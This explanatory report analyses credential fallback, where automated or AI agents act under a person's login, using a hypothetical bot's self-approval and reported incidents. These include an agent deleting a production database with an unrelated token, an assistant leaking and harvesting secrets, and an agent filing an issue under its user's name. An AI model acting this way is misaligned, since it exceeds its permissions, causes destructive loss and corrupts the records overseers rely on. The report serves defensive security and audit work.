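# Credential fallback in automated agents: who acted, who approved, and when to stop

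## What is credential fallback?

Credential fallback happens when a program cannot use the password, key or token meant for it and continues with another one. The replacement may belong to a person, such as an engineer who once logged in on the same machine. Many online services identify who is acting only by the credential sent with a request, so they record that person as the actor. Ordinary scripts can fall back this way, and so can AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Unlike a fixed script, an agent can also decide for itself to look for another login when the first one fails.

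A hypothetical company keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Each proposed change is a pull request, which colleagues can read before it merges into the main code. The repository requires one approval from someone other than the author. The company's agent, release-bot, has its own account and prepares new versions of the software. Last month Alice, an engineer on the team, needed to fix something on the machine where release-bot runs. She logged in there, and her login is still on the machine.

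One night release-bot opens a pull request that raises the version number and changes a few configuration files. It then runs a script whose last step submits an approving review. An engineer wrote the script for pull requests that people open, and nobody made an exception for release-bot's own. The script requests release-bot's token from the company's secret store, but the request fails because the token expired a few minutes earlier. The script then runs the same review command with the login it finds on the machine, which is Alice's, and the command succeeds. The repository now records that Alice approved the change, although she was asleep and has never seen it.

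Even with a working token of its own, release-bot could not have approved its pull request. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, so the step would have ended in an error message. When release-bot uses Alice's login, the author and the approver are different accounts, and the change can merge.

### Who the repository thinks it is dealing with

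A principal is an identity that a computer system believes is making a request. The identity may be that of a person, a program or an organisation's account. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Alice's account and release-bot's account are separate principals. A credential is anything the system accepts as proof of a principal, such as a password, key or token.

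Many of the credentials that programs use are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on their use, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A cloakroom ticket works the same way, since the attendant hands the coat to whoever presents the ticket.

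Alice's stored login is a personal access token, a string that a GitHub user generates to use in place of a password on the command line or in requests from programs. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the token can do whatever its owner can, within any limits set on it, and is meant for access on the owner's behalf. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App instead, which gives the software its own identity.

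Programs can also have ordinary accounts. Imperial College London's *Service accounts* uses "service account", "bot account" and "machine user" as names for an account that exists for automation. release-bot has such an account. GitHub attributes every action, including a pull request review, to the user account behind it, for machine users as well as people.

When a request arrives, authentication establishes which principal is asking, and authorisation determines whether that principal may do what it asks. Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a server should answer an expired or revoked token with status code 401, and a token without sufficient privileges with 403. After a 401, the program has failed to show that it is release-bot, whereas after a 403, the system has accepted the token and decided that it does not permit the action. A program that switches to Alice's login after a 403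 is therefore getting round that decision. In either case, Alice's token passes both checks because it is genuine and she has the right to approve, but it does not show whether she is at the keyboard.

An audit log lists which principal did what, and when. An approval record is stored evidence that a named principal consented to a particular action or change. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens what an agent may do.

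GitHub stores little evidence by comparison. The sample record in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* contains the reviewer's login, the word APPROVED, the time, and an identifier for the commit, which is a saved state of the code. It has no field for the program that sent the request. A single request with a bearer token can create such a record. The request needs no comment, and if it names no commit, GitHub attaches the review to the latest one. The script can therefore approve in Alice's name without specifying which version of the code she supposedly read. The API offers no way to delete a submitted review.

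### The definition, and why the principal matters

Credential fallback in the broad sense occurs when these conditions all hold:

- somebody has designated a credential for an action (the intended credential);
- that credential is missing or has expired, or the system refuses it;
- the program, or the software around it, continues with the same action under another credential.

From here on, unless otherwise noted, this report uses the term in its narrower sense, which adds a fourth condition, that the other credential belongs to a different principal. The definition does not depend on what the program knew or intended, so both a script that checks a fixed list of places for logins and an agent that reasons its way to Alice's token can fall back.

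To see what the fourth condition adds, suppose release-bot's account has two tokens and the script switches to the second when the first expires. GitHub still logs release-bot because both tokens belong to that account. Let P(c) be the principal that a system finds when it receives credential c. A bare log entry for action a at time t is then the triple (P(c), a, t). Replacing c with another credential c′ leaves the entry correct as long as P(c′) = P(c). If P(c′) is Alice, the first term changes even though the same program performed the same action, and nothing in a or t shows the switch. Attribution, which means establishing which person or program performed a recorded action, starts from that first term.

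Fallback also weakens the evidence from entries that Alice did make, because once two parties act through her account, an entry under her name no longer proves by itself that she acted. Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal that several individuals may use a "protection group". Fallback turns Alice's account into something like one without anybody deciding that it should. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), no downstream log separates an agent's action under a person's credential from the person's own. That is true of a log that holds only the triple, but it is probably too strong as a general claim, because logs that also keep a network address or a token identifier may help an investigator tell the two apart.

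*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "principal attribution failure", in which an organisation has identified the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable person or body. Shared accounts are one cause. A fallback to Alice's login creates the reverse problem, because the record shows Alice but not the agent.

A switch between credentials within one account can still be harmful. Suppose release-bot's first token is a fine-grained GitHub token limited to one repository, and its second is an older "classic" token, which GitHub warns can access every repository that the user can reach within its organisations. The log still names the right actor, but a mistake can now do far more damage. A switch from release-bot to another bot's account does make the attribution wrong, although no person is blamed. Whether the principal changes affects only who is named in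 the record, so the authority behind each credential must be checked separately.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily language-model agents use the wrong person's login. They ran agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. In the stored notes that an agent received with its task, they replaced its user's login for one app with another user's valid login. When the notes did not name the login's owner, each of seven models acted in the other user's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Without stored notes, none did. When the researchers put the right login back beside the wrong one for two of the models, the count fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

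The missing credential therefore seems to be the main reason agents use a stranger's login, and no attacker has to be involved. The percentages need careful interpretation, though. According to the notes, the stranger's login was the user's own record and the agent could log in directly, so using it was arguably just following instructions. So and colleagues designed the test as a high-risk case, not as an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Unlike on the night at the repository, the agents in the test could have fetched their own user's password, which was missing from the notes, through another interface.

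### Four cases at the edge

Suppose release-bot never had its own account, and its developer put Alice's token into the configuration on the first day. This is impersonation, which means acting with another's credential so that the receiving system sees only that other principal. It is not fallback, because Alice's token is the intended credential and has not failed. As with fallback, the log shows release-bot's actions under Alice's name, but here it does so for all of them. One reason Imperial College London gives for not automating with one's own token is that automated activity becomes harder to distinguish from manual changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also advises against running agents on the credentials of the people they serve. A permanent arrangement has one small advantage over fallback, since the team can know about it and write it down. Fallback happens only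 when release-bot's own token fails, so its actions are logged under its own name on most nights and under Alice's on a few.

Alice might instead knowingly delegate one task, asking release-bot to publish tonight's version and giving it her token for that purpose. This is not fallback either, because she chose the credential and agreed to its use. But if GitHub receives only her bearer token, the log entry looks like any other entry of hers, and any evidence of her consent is in a chat message. Delegation in the strict sense lets the receiving system see both parties, and a token that names both principals can carry that information. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues for this arrangement, in which the agent proves the scope it has received and stays distinguishable from the user.

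The delegated task can still turn into fallback later. If release-bot keeps Alice's token and uses it next week for a different job, after its own has expired, all four conditions for fallback hold. Alice consented to only one release. Zhou and Zhang describe a task grant as delegating part of a user's authority under stated conditions. Here the grant's conditions have lapsed, although the token still works.

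The standard defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use, so a thief who copies Alice's token and approves a change with it can leave the same approval record that release-bot left. This theft isn't credential fallback, because the thief had no credential of his own that was supposed to do the job and failed. Theft and fallback probably also require different detection methods. A connection from an unfamiliar address may reveal a thief, but release-bot connects from a company-owned machine at its usual hour, so its traffic may look normal.

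Retrying with a refreshed token is the everyday case, and it is usually harmless. Tokens are designed to expire. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a second, "refresh" token. When a server rejects an expired token, the standard allows the program to request a new one and try again. If the new token belongs to release-bot's account, this is fallback in the broad sense at most, and the log stays correct. But even a step called "refresh" is fallback in the full sense if it requests a token for whoever is logged in on the machine, because it would return Alice's.

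### Failing closed and failing open

When a required check or credential is unavailable, a system fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it lets the action proceed. For example, a door lock fails closed if it stays locked in a power cut and fails open if it releases.

The names vary between trades. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) bulletin on doors in research buildings, uses "fail secure" for a lock that stays shut and "fail safe" for one that opens, because "safe" there refers to the safety of people who need to get through. The closest entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is *fail secure*, which describes a way of shutting down that prevents the loss of a secure state when something breaks.

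By these definitions, the script on release-bot's machine failed open because it went ahead when the credential it needed was unavailable. The repository did not fail, since it received a valid token, matched it to Alice's account, and confirmed that she may approve changes she did not write. Even a stricter test of whether the token was genuine would have accepted it.

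## How does an agent come to act with a person's credential?

The review command in release-bot's script belongs to gh, GitHub's command-line program, which has a built-in list of places to look for a token, including stored logins like Alice's. Nobody at the company told release-bot to use her login. In other cases, an operator deliberately writes the fallback into a script. An agent that runs on a language model may also look for another credential after an error, even when neither the tool nor the operator arranged a fallback.

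### How gh chooses a token

A credential chain is an ordered list of places where a program looks for a credential. The program uses the first credential it finds. The chain in gh begins with environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. According to GitHub's *gh environment*, gh checks GH_TOKEN first, then GITHUB_TOKEN, and a token in either takes precedence over a stored login.

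A stored login is a credential that stays on a machine after an engineer signs in. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, gh opens a browser for the engineer to sign in, then saves the resulting token in the operating system's credential store. If that store is missing or faulty, gh writes the token to a plain text file. The same page recommends environment variables for automation, so an engineer whose script sets GH_TOKEN is following GitHub's advice.

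On the night of the release, the lookup went as follows:

1. The script copied the secret store's answer into GH_TOKEN. The answer was empty because release-bot's token had expired.
2. gh found nothing in GH_TOKEN and nothing in GITHUB_TOKEN.
3. gh turned to the stored logins and found the token that Alice had left there last month.
4. gh sent the approving review with Alice's token, and GitHub accepted it.

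The second step depends on what counts as an empty variable. GitHub also publishes the lookup as a library, go-gh. Debian's *auth.go*, part of the copy of go-gh that the Debian operating system distributes, accepts a variable if it holds any text, without checking with GitHub whether the token still works. If gh applies the same test, an expired token in GH_TOKEN would have stopped release-bot, because gh would have sent it, GitHub would have returned a 401 error, and the review would have failed. So the same expiry can end in an error message if the script passes on the expired token, or in Alice's approval if it passes on an empty value.

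mise, a tool that installs software for developers, also takes the first token it finds on its list of eight sources. Its documentation warns that a wrong or expired token near the top can hide a working one further down. That is a nuisance for an engineer whose installation fails, but on release-bot's machine the same behaviour would have prevented the false approval.

Two programs on one machine can also act as different principals. mise does not read GH_TOKEN by itself, but the seventh place on its list is the file where gh may have saved a login. If release-bot's token is in GH_TOKEN, Alice's is in that file, and nothing higher on mise's list holds a token, gh acts as release-bot and mise acts as Alice.

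Which token the go-gh code picks also depends on the type of server. For a repository on a GitHub server that the company runs itself, the code checks GH_ENTERPRISE_TOKEN and GITHUB_ENTERPRISE_TOKEN, then the stored logins. It normally wouldn't read a valid release-bot token in GH_TOKEN, and if Alice had logged in to that server, it would pick her token.

All of this requires that release-bot's processes can access Alice's login and that her token still works a month later. By default, gh stores its configuration in the home folder of the operating-system user who runs it, so release-bot usually couldn't access a login that Alice made under her own user account on the machine. But an engineer repairing an agent may well work under the agent's user account, because that is where the fault appears. Depending on the GitHub server and its settings, gh receives either a token that does not expire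 or one that gh renews automatically, and both can remain valid long after the repair.

Alice's leftover login is an ambient credential, meaning one that any program in the environment can use without having been given it for a task. Software for running agents may use such credentials by default. In OpenClaw, for example, agents' tools follow the ordinary gh lookup, including the keyring, unless an administrator chooses a managed identity. With a managed identity, OpenClaw's own command runner does not fall back to that lookup.

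### The same code on a laptop and on a server

Cloud providers build credential chains into the libraries that programs use to sign in, mainly so that developers can run the same code everywhere. Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for Python* describes DefaultAzureCredential, a ten-step chain for the Azure cloud service.

Its first three steps, meant for servers, check for environment variables that identify the application, then for a workload identity, then for a managed identity. The last two are identities that Azure supplies to software running on its own machines. Steps four to eight look for a developer's existing logins in various tools. The sixth, for example, uses the account of whoever last ran `az login`, the sign-in command of Azure's command-line program. The ninth would open a browser for a fresh login, but Microsoft switches it off by default. The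 tenth uses the account signed in to the operating system, if an extra package is installed.

Suppose Alice tries out release-bot's code on her laptop after running `az login` that morning. Microsoft's guide includes a sample log of this situation. The library first finds that the environment variables are incomplete. It then tries the address where an Azure machine would get its managed identity, but gets no response because the laptop is not an Azure machine. It finds no account from the programming tools Visual Studio or Visual Studio Code. Then it tries Azure's command-line program, receives a token for the developer's account, and stops searching.

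When Alice moves the code to an Azure server that has a managed identity, the library finds that identity at the third step and stops before the sixth. The machine therefore determines which principal the same code authenticates as. Microsoft presents this as a benefit because the program can move from development to production without changes to its authentication code. But it makes Alice's test less informative, because the test succeeded with her permissions and release-bot's identity on the server may have fewer.

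When a server's own identity is unavailable, what happens next depends on whether that identity is broken or was never set up. In the .NET version of Microsoft's library, a server credential that can request a token but does not receive one stops the chain with an error. Since version 1.10.1, credentials from developer tools have passed control to the next step after any error. A managed identity that exists but malfunctions should therefore end the search. If nobody set up a managed identity, the search continues and can reach a login that an engineer left on the server. The Python guide gives only the general rule that a failed step leads to the next one, so a team has to check how its own library and version behave.

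Microsoft advises developers to replace the chain with one specific credential once they deploy a program, partly because anyone who changes the environment variables on a machine can change how every program there signs in. Microsoft's *Azure Authentication Changes in Semantic Kernel Python* (2025) explains that the company has also removed the chain as a default from Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building AI applications and agents. Earlier versions used DefaultAzureCredential for Azure's AI services whenever the developer had specified no credential, so an agent could run on a developer's login even though its code did not mention credentials. Since version 1.36.0, the toolkit reports an error instead. Microsoft argued that a broad fallback can hide configuration mistakes, and that dedicated identities are easier to control and audit.

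Google Cloud's chain, Application Default Credentials, checks only three places, and it tries the developer's login before the server's identity. The library first checks an environment variable that points to a credential file. It then looks for a file that a developer creates by running a login command, and finally for the service account attached to the server.

If Alice once ran that login command on a Google server under release-bot's user account, release-bot's code will use her file even though the server's service account works. This is not credential fallback as defined here, because no credential has failed, but Google's systems still receive Alice's credential where the team expected release-bot's. Unless Alice set narrower limits, tokens from that file have a scope that covers all of Google Cloud, though they only allow what her account is permitted to do. Google says the search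 order does not reflect the merit of each location, and it prefers the attached service account for production.

In all three chains, an engineer can find out in advance which credential comes next by reading the documentation and checking the machine. But a team has little reason to check while everything works. On most nights release-bot's own token is at the top of the list, so Alice's login makes no difference.

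### When an operator writes the fallback

Raxx's *Agent GitHub identity*, the internal documentation of a small software project, describes a script with a deliberate fallback. The project uses AI agents for jobs such as writing features, reviewing security and sorting tasks. Originally, they all used the operator's personal access token on GitHub, so a comment under his name might have come from him or from the security agent. The agents' activity also filled his notifications.

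The project therefore created three GitHub Apps as identities for different groups of agents. It also wrote a wrapper script that collects the App's private key from a secret store and uses it to sign a request to GitHub, which returns a token that lasts an hour. The wrapper puts this token in GH_TOKEN, runs one command with it, and discards it.

If the wrapper cannot obtain a bot token, it runs the command with the operator's personal token and prints a warning. According to the documentation, this fallback lets the agent still complete its task. The documentation also states that "Auditability beats convenience" and therefore forbids using the operator's token without a logged warning.

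The warning only partly serves that principle. It appears in the error output on the machine that ran the command, while GitHub receives only the operator's token. Someone with both records can match them, but a colleague reading the pull request on GitHub sees the operator's name and has no reason to look for a warning on another machine. If release-bot's script had printed the same kind of warning, GitHub would still have shown the approval as Alice's.

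Missing settings are enough to trigger the fallback. The first entry in the common failures table of Raxx's *Agent bot-token setup runbook* is a message that the secret store's settings are missing and the wrapper is "falling back to operator PAT" (personal access token). The suggested fix is to reload the settings in the terminal. Until someone notices the message and does this, every agent command that goes through the wrapper runs as the operator.

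The wrapper also falls back when GitHub rejects the bot's credentials, and Raxx lists a revoked App as one possible cause. Suppose the operator revokes the security agent's bot because the agent is misbehaving. The agent's next command through the wrapper would then run with the operator's own token, which almost certainly allows more than the bot's credentials did. The bot could only read the project's code, whereas agents that push changes had previously used the operator's token.

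According to the project's records, a change of GitHub organisation on 9 May 2026 left the wrapper's settings pointing at App installations that no longer existed, so requests for bot tokens failed. After a failure like that, the wrapper's rule is to run every command with the operator's token until somebody corrects the settings.

Raxx has since added a stricter method for agents that start automatically. The program that launches an agent first obtains the bot token and puts it in the agent's environment. If the launcher cannot match the type of agent to a bot, it must refuse to start the agent, because a silent fallback would break the attribution that the bots exist to provide. The documentation lists this method as preferred, but the project still supports the wrapper, which falls back when a token request fails. The operator may have been more willing to allow that fallback because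 a failed token request can interrupt work already under way, whereas a missing entry in the list of agents stops work before it begins.

Commits from these agents carry the operator's name even when the bot tokens work. Git, the program that records versions of the code, takes a commit's author from its settings, which Raxx has postponed changing.

This evidence comes from one small project's documentation, so it doesn't show how many operators write similar scripts. It does show that an operator who had thought carefully about attribution, and had built separate identities to protect it, still chose to fall back to a person's credential when those identities failed.

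### When the model looks for another credential

A chain or a wrapper uses credential sources that somebody chose in advance. An agent built on a language model can look beyond them, because it chooses its next action based on the task and what has just gone wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, began searching the machine for other API tokens, which are credentials a program uses to send requests to a service.

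Anthropic classes this as overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes more initiative than the user would approve, such as by using a credential it happened to find. This is hard to catch because it resembles ordinary problem-solving. When a program cannot find a file in one folder, it is usually sensible to look in another, and a model may treat a missing credential the same way. But somebody may have issued the second credential for a different task, which is why Anthropic blocks the search. The company does not say whether the agent in its example of such a search found a token or used one.

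An agent found and used a person's credential at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

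The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for deleting the volume, which contained PocketOS's production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and its customers had to manage without their recent bookings.

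Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April reporting the recovery. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirmed it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Railway changed its API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours.

Crane's account is the main source for what the agent did before the deletion. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* is based on his post, so it adds no independent evidence. Abdelwahab's article does support the central point, that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the request because the token was valid. Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer, which said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.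 But a model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway let users restrict tokens. Crane wrote that it did not, so every token was effectively all-powerful. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but this one was "account scoped", the broadest type, and the token creation process did not make the choice clear. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) also describes a long-lived, account-scoped token on a developer's machine.

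The token therefore carried the authority of a whole account, although Crane had made it for one service job. Neither side shows that it was a personal login like Alice's or says which account the agent's original credential belonged to, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the principal changed. The agent also used the token for a deletion it had thought of itself, whereas release-bot's script repeated the same review command with a different login. The PocketOS case is strong evidence that an agent may pick up a credential intended for something else after an authentication problem, but weaker evidence of fallback to a person's identity.

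TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two further cases from the security company NordLayer and its monitoring product, AI Scout. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing a token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also contained production passwords, a token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

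The assistant then started work in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It gathered all the environment variables on the computer, including further passwords and credentials, instead of stopping or asking the engineer for a token. Afterwards it acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. TechRadar does not report that the assistant used anything it had gathered to log in anywhere. The case shows the search that can precede a fallback, and that the search alone can do harm, since the credentials had left the company whether or not the assistant used them.

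In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, where the company kept its documentation, but the company's official connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. If the token was the employee's own, Confluence would presumably have treated the assistant's requests as the employee's. Unlike Alice, this employee knew about the switch and had proposed it, but may not have had the authority to bypass the company's restriction.

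NordLayer is the only source for both cases, and TechRadar does not identify the companies involved. NordLayer sells the product that detected the incidents, so it benefits from publicity about them. This probably affected which incidents it chose to publicise, but it is no reason to think they didn't happen.

### How often does it happen?

The number of fallbacks in an organisation over a year is roughly N × p × q × r. N is the number of times agents need a credential, and p is the share of those times when the intended credential is missing, expired or refused. q is the share of those failures in which another principal's credential is available, and r is the share of those in which the agent or its software uses that credential.

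For a credential chain, r is close to 1 by design. If GH_TOKEN and GITHUB_TOKEN are empty and the store holds a working login of Alice's, gh will use that login every time. How often chains cause fallback therefore depends on how often agents' tokens fail (p) and how many engineers leave logins on the machines where agents run (q).

For a language model, r depends on the model, the task and its instructions. The AppWorld experiment in *Whose Credential Is It?* comes closest to measuring r, but the researchers fixed p and q at 1 by removing the right login and supplying a wrong one.

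Anthropic's figures for auto mode measure how often a safeguard missed dangerous actions, so they cannot be used to estimate r. Auto mode uses a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an agent's proposed action. Anthropic tested it on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The complete system let through 17% of them, or about nine. The 52 actions include deletions and other commands unrelated to credentials, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions it took to collect the set. It says the set is small because an agent must first attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone must then notice and label it.

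The misses still help explain why credential use is hard to check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. If Alice asked an agent to publish tonight's version, a similar classifier might take that as permission to use any login that works. Anthropic says it also documented overeager behaviour in the system card, or published safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

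Surveys cover whole organisations, but in more general terms. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* summarises a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity-security software. The respondents were IT and security leaders and other employees, but the article does not say how many there were. Of the leaders, 99.7% said their organisations had a formal policy on which data AI tools could access. About 51% of organisations checked AI access against policy in real time, and 42% of the leaders said theirs had no automatic way to remove access when an agent's session ended. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorised it. Among employees, 76% said they had bypassed the approval needed to use AI tools on work systems.

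Some of these answers are relevant to q. If access outlasts the session in many organisations, then leftover credentials like Alice's are probably common. IT leaders also told Delinea that they limit an agent to a person's existing permissions, and such an agent may be using that person's access from the start. But the survey asked mainly about access to data, and an agent can see too much data even with its own credential. None of the figures Help Net Security reports counts cases in which an agent switched to someone else's credential. The respondents were also describing their own organisations to a company that sells products to address the problem.

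Counting real cases is harder still, because a successful fallback leaves little to notice. PocketOS discovered that its agent had used the token because the database disappeared. Fewer than one in five of Delinea's respondents detected their most recent case of an AI tool exceeding its intended access while it was happening, and many took a day or longer to detect it. At the hypothetical company, the new version is out and the pull request shows the one approval that the rules require. Only Alice could say that something is wrong, and she would have to read the list of her own reviews and find one that she doesn't remember.

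## Why does the audit log name the wrong actor?

GitHub recorded release-bot's approval under Alice's name because the request used her token. The name in a log entry is therefore good evidence of whose credential was used, but weaker evidence of who used it.

### From request to log entry

When gh submitted the review, it sent GitHub an instruction to approve the pull request, with Alice's token in a line at the top of the request. In the standard by Jones and Hardt, the server validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request. For the review, that works roughly as follows:

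1. GitHub checks that the token is genuine and still in force.
2. It looks up the account that owns the token and finds Alice's.
3. It checks that Alice's account may approve this pull request.
4. It stores the review and writes a log entry with Alice's account as the actor.

These steps establish that whatever sent the request had Alice's token. They don't check who started gh or who decided that the change should be approved.

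GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields that a log entry can hold besides a name, an action and a time. They include the type of credential, an identifier for the request, a hash of the token (a fingerprint computed from it), and the user agent, a short text in which the sending program identifies itself. These fields describe the credential and the request, but an investigator still has to infer who made the request.

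Making the token harder to steal would not have changed the log entry. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes tokens that work only if the sender can prove possession of a matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But if Alice's login had left both the token and a usable key on release-bot's machine, gh could have supplied both. GitHub would then have had stronger proof of possession, but it would still have logged the action under Alice's name.

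### One Git change, several names

A change is linked to several names besides the reviewer's. Git records an author and a committer in each commit, and someone may also sign the commit with a cryptographic key. An account then pushes (uploads) the commit to GitHub, and the same or another account opens the pull request. These identities come from different sources and can differ even when nothing has gone wrong.

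| Identity | Where it comes from | Does a fallback to Alice's login change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer | Git's settings on the machine | No, if the settings stay the same |
| Signing key | The private key that signs the commit | Only if the software also switches keys |
| Account that pushed | The owner of the token or key that Git uses for the upload | Yes, if the push uses Alice's credential |
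| Account that opened the pull request | The owner of the token in that request | Yes, if that request uses her token |
| Account that approved | The owner of the token in the review request | Yes, and on the night in question only this one |

release-bot's token expired after it had pushed its commits and opened the pull request, so those steps carry its own name and only the approval carries Alice's. If the token had expired earlier, and the script had used Alice's login for everything, GitHub would have recorded her as the author of the pull request. It would then have refused her approval of her own pull request. A longer failure would have put more false entries in the log and, oddly, prevented the false approval.

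The author and committer fields in a Git commit are free text, and Git's documentation covers authentication under a separate option. In a 2019 documentation patch, brian m. carlson noted that these fields hold personal names by convention, but Git does not enforce this. GitHub makes the text look more official by linking the commit to an account. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, it does this by matching the email address in the commit to one on the account. The profile beside a commit may therefore belong to someone who has never seen it.

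ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* dissects a forged example. The commit bears the name and email address of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web company Vercel, and GitHub's data links it to his account. It also has a web address inside actions/checkout, a repository belonging to GitHub itself, although nobody merged it there. GitHub shares stored commits between a repository and its copies, so a commit in a copy is also reachable through the original's address. The commit's date is 9 January 2026, but whoever makes a commit can set that too.

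A signature is better evidence because making one requires the private key, but it shows only that someone or something with the key signed the commit. If Alice also left a signing key on release-bot's machine, and Git is configured there to use it, release-bot's commits could carry her valid signature. When a signed commit's author and committer differ, GitHub may mark it "Partially verified". GitHub's *About commit signature verification* warns that the signature on such a commit doesn't guarantee the author's consent.

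Alice can partly protect her name on commits. By default, GitHub shows no warning on an unsigned commit, but GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* describes a "vigilant mode" that would mark unsigned commits under her name as "Unverified". Vigilant mode would not have flagged the approval, because an approving review is not a commit.

### How much can a clue establish?

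On a hypothetical day, Alice's account shows 50 actions. An agent using her login performed 30 and Alice performed 20. Someone who knows only these totals should give a randomly chosen entry a 40% chance of being hers.

Suppose the log also records a client label, such as the user-agent string. The agent mostly works through one program, and that program's label appears on 27 of the agent's 30 actions. Alice sometimes runs the same program, so the label also appears on 4 of her 20 actions.

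| | With the label | Without the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Alice's actions | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 31 | 19 | 50 |

The probability that an entry is Alice's is 4/31 (about 13%) if it has the label and 16/19 (about 84%) if it doesn't. Both are far from 40%, so an investigator can use the label to decide which entries to look at first. But someone who attributed every labelled entry to the agent and every other entry to Alice would get seven of the 50 wrong, and couldn't tell from the label which seven. If Alice's job depends on a single entry, a 13% or 16% chance of error is far too high.

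The result also depends on how often the agent uses her account:

odds that a labelled entry is hers = (her actions ÷ agent's actions) × (her label rate ÷ agent's label rate)

With the figures above, this is (20/30) × (20%/90%) = 4/27, which matches the table. But release-bot borrows Alice's login only on the few nights when its own token fails. If it had performed just one of the 50 actions, with the same label rates, the odds would be (49/1) × (20%/90%), or about 11 to 1, so a labelled entry would be hers with a probability of about 92%. To interpret the label, the team needs a rough idea of how often fallback happens, which it usually doesn't have. A program can also send whatever user agent its developer chooses, so an update could suddenly change the label.

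The token's hash is often a better clue. If Alice's login on release-bot's machine has a token that she uses nowhere else, every log entry with that token's hash came from that machine or from someone who copied the token. Entries from her laptop would have a different hash. If she pasted the same personal access token into both machines, all the entries would have the same hash, and it couldn't show which machine they came from.

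Even a token unique to the machine leaves some doubt, because Alice used it during last month's repair and could have connected again that night. A record of who logged in to the machine might rule this out. Clues are more useful together when they can fail for different reasons. A client label and a network address are a weaker pair, because Alice would produce both if she ran gh on that machine.

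### Blame and deniability

An investigator who trusts the name in the log may blame Alice for something the agent did. The log shows her account, a valid token and an action she was entitled to take. She would have to prove that she did not send the request, which would be hard if she was asleep at the time.

The opposite error is to excuse Alice for something she did. Suppose she approves a careless change herself and, when it causes damage, says release-bot must have used her login. Her claim is believable once everyone knows that release-bot can reach it. If the company demands more proof before blaming her, it will blame her wrongly less often but accept more false denials. Reducing both errors takes better evidence. Whether Alice is responsible for an act she did not perform is a separate question.

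In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, the developer Nikola Balić describes having to give such an explanation. He had left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running overnight on a virtual machine to find out why his firmware stalled during startup in Wokwi, an electronics emulator. The agent could use gh with Balić's login. When it made no progress, it filed a public issue under his name in Wokwi's repository, with steps to reproduce the fault and logs from both the failing program and a working one. Balić thought it was a reasonable bug report, but he had never approved it.

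Uri Shaked, who maintains Wokwi, assumed Balić had filed the issue and asked whether he had solved the problem. Balić explained that the agent had filed it. Shaked thanked him and said Wokwi wanted to learn how people used it with coding agents. Balić considered himself lucky, because another maintainer might have treated the issue as spam or banned his account.

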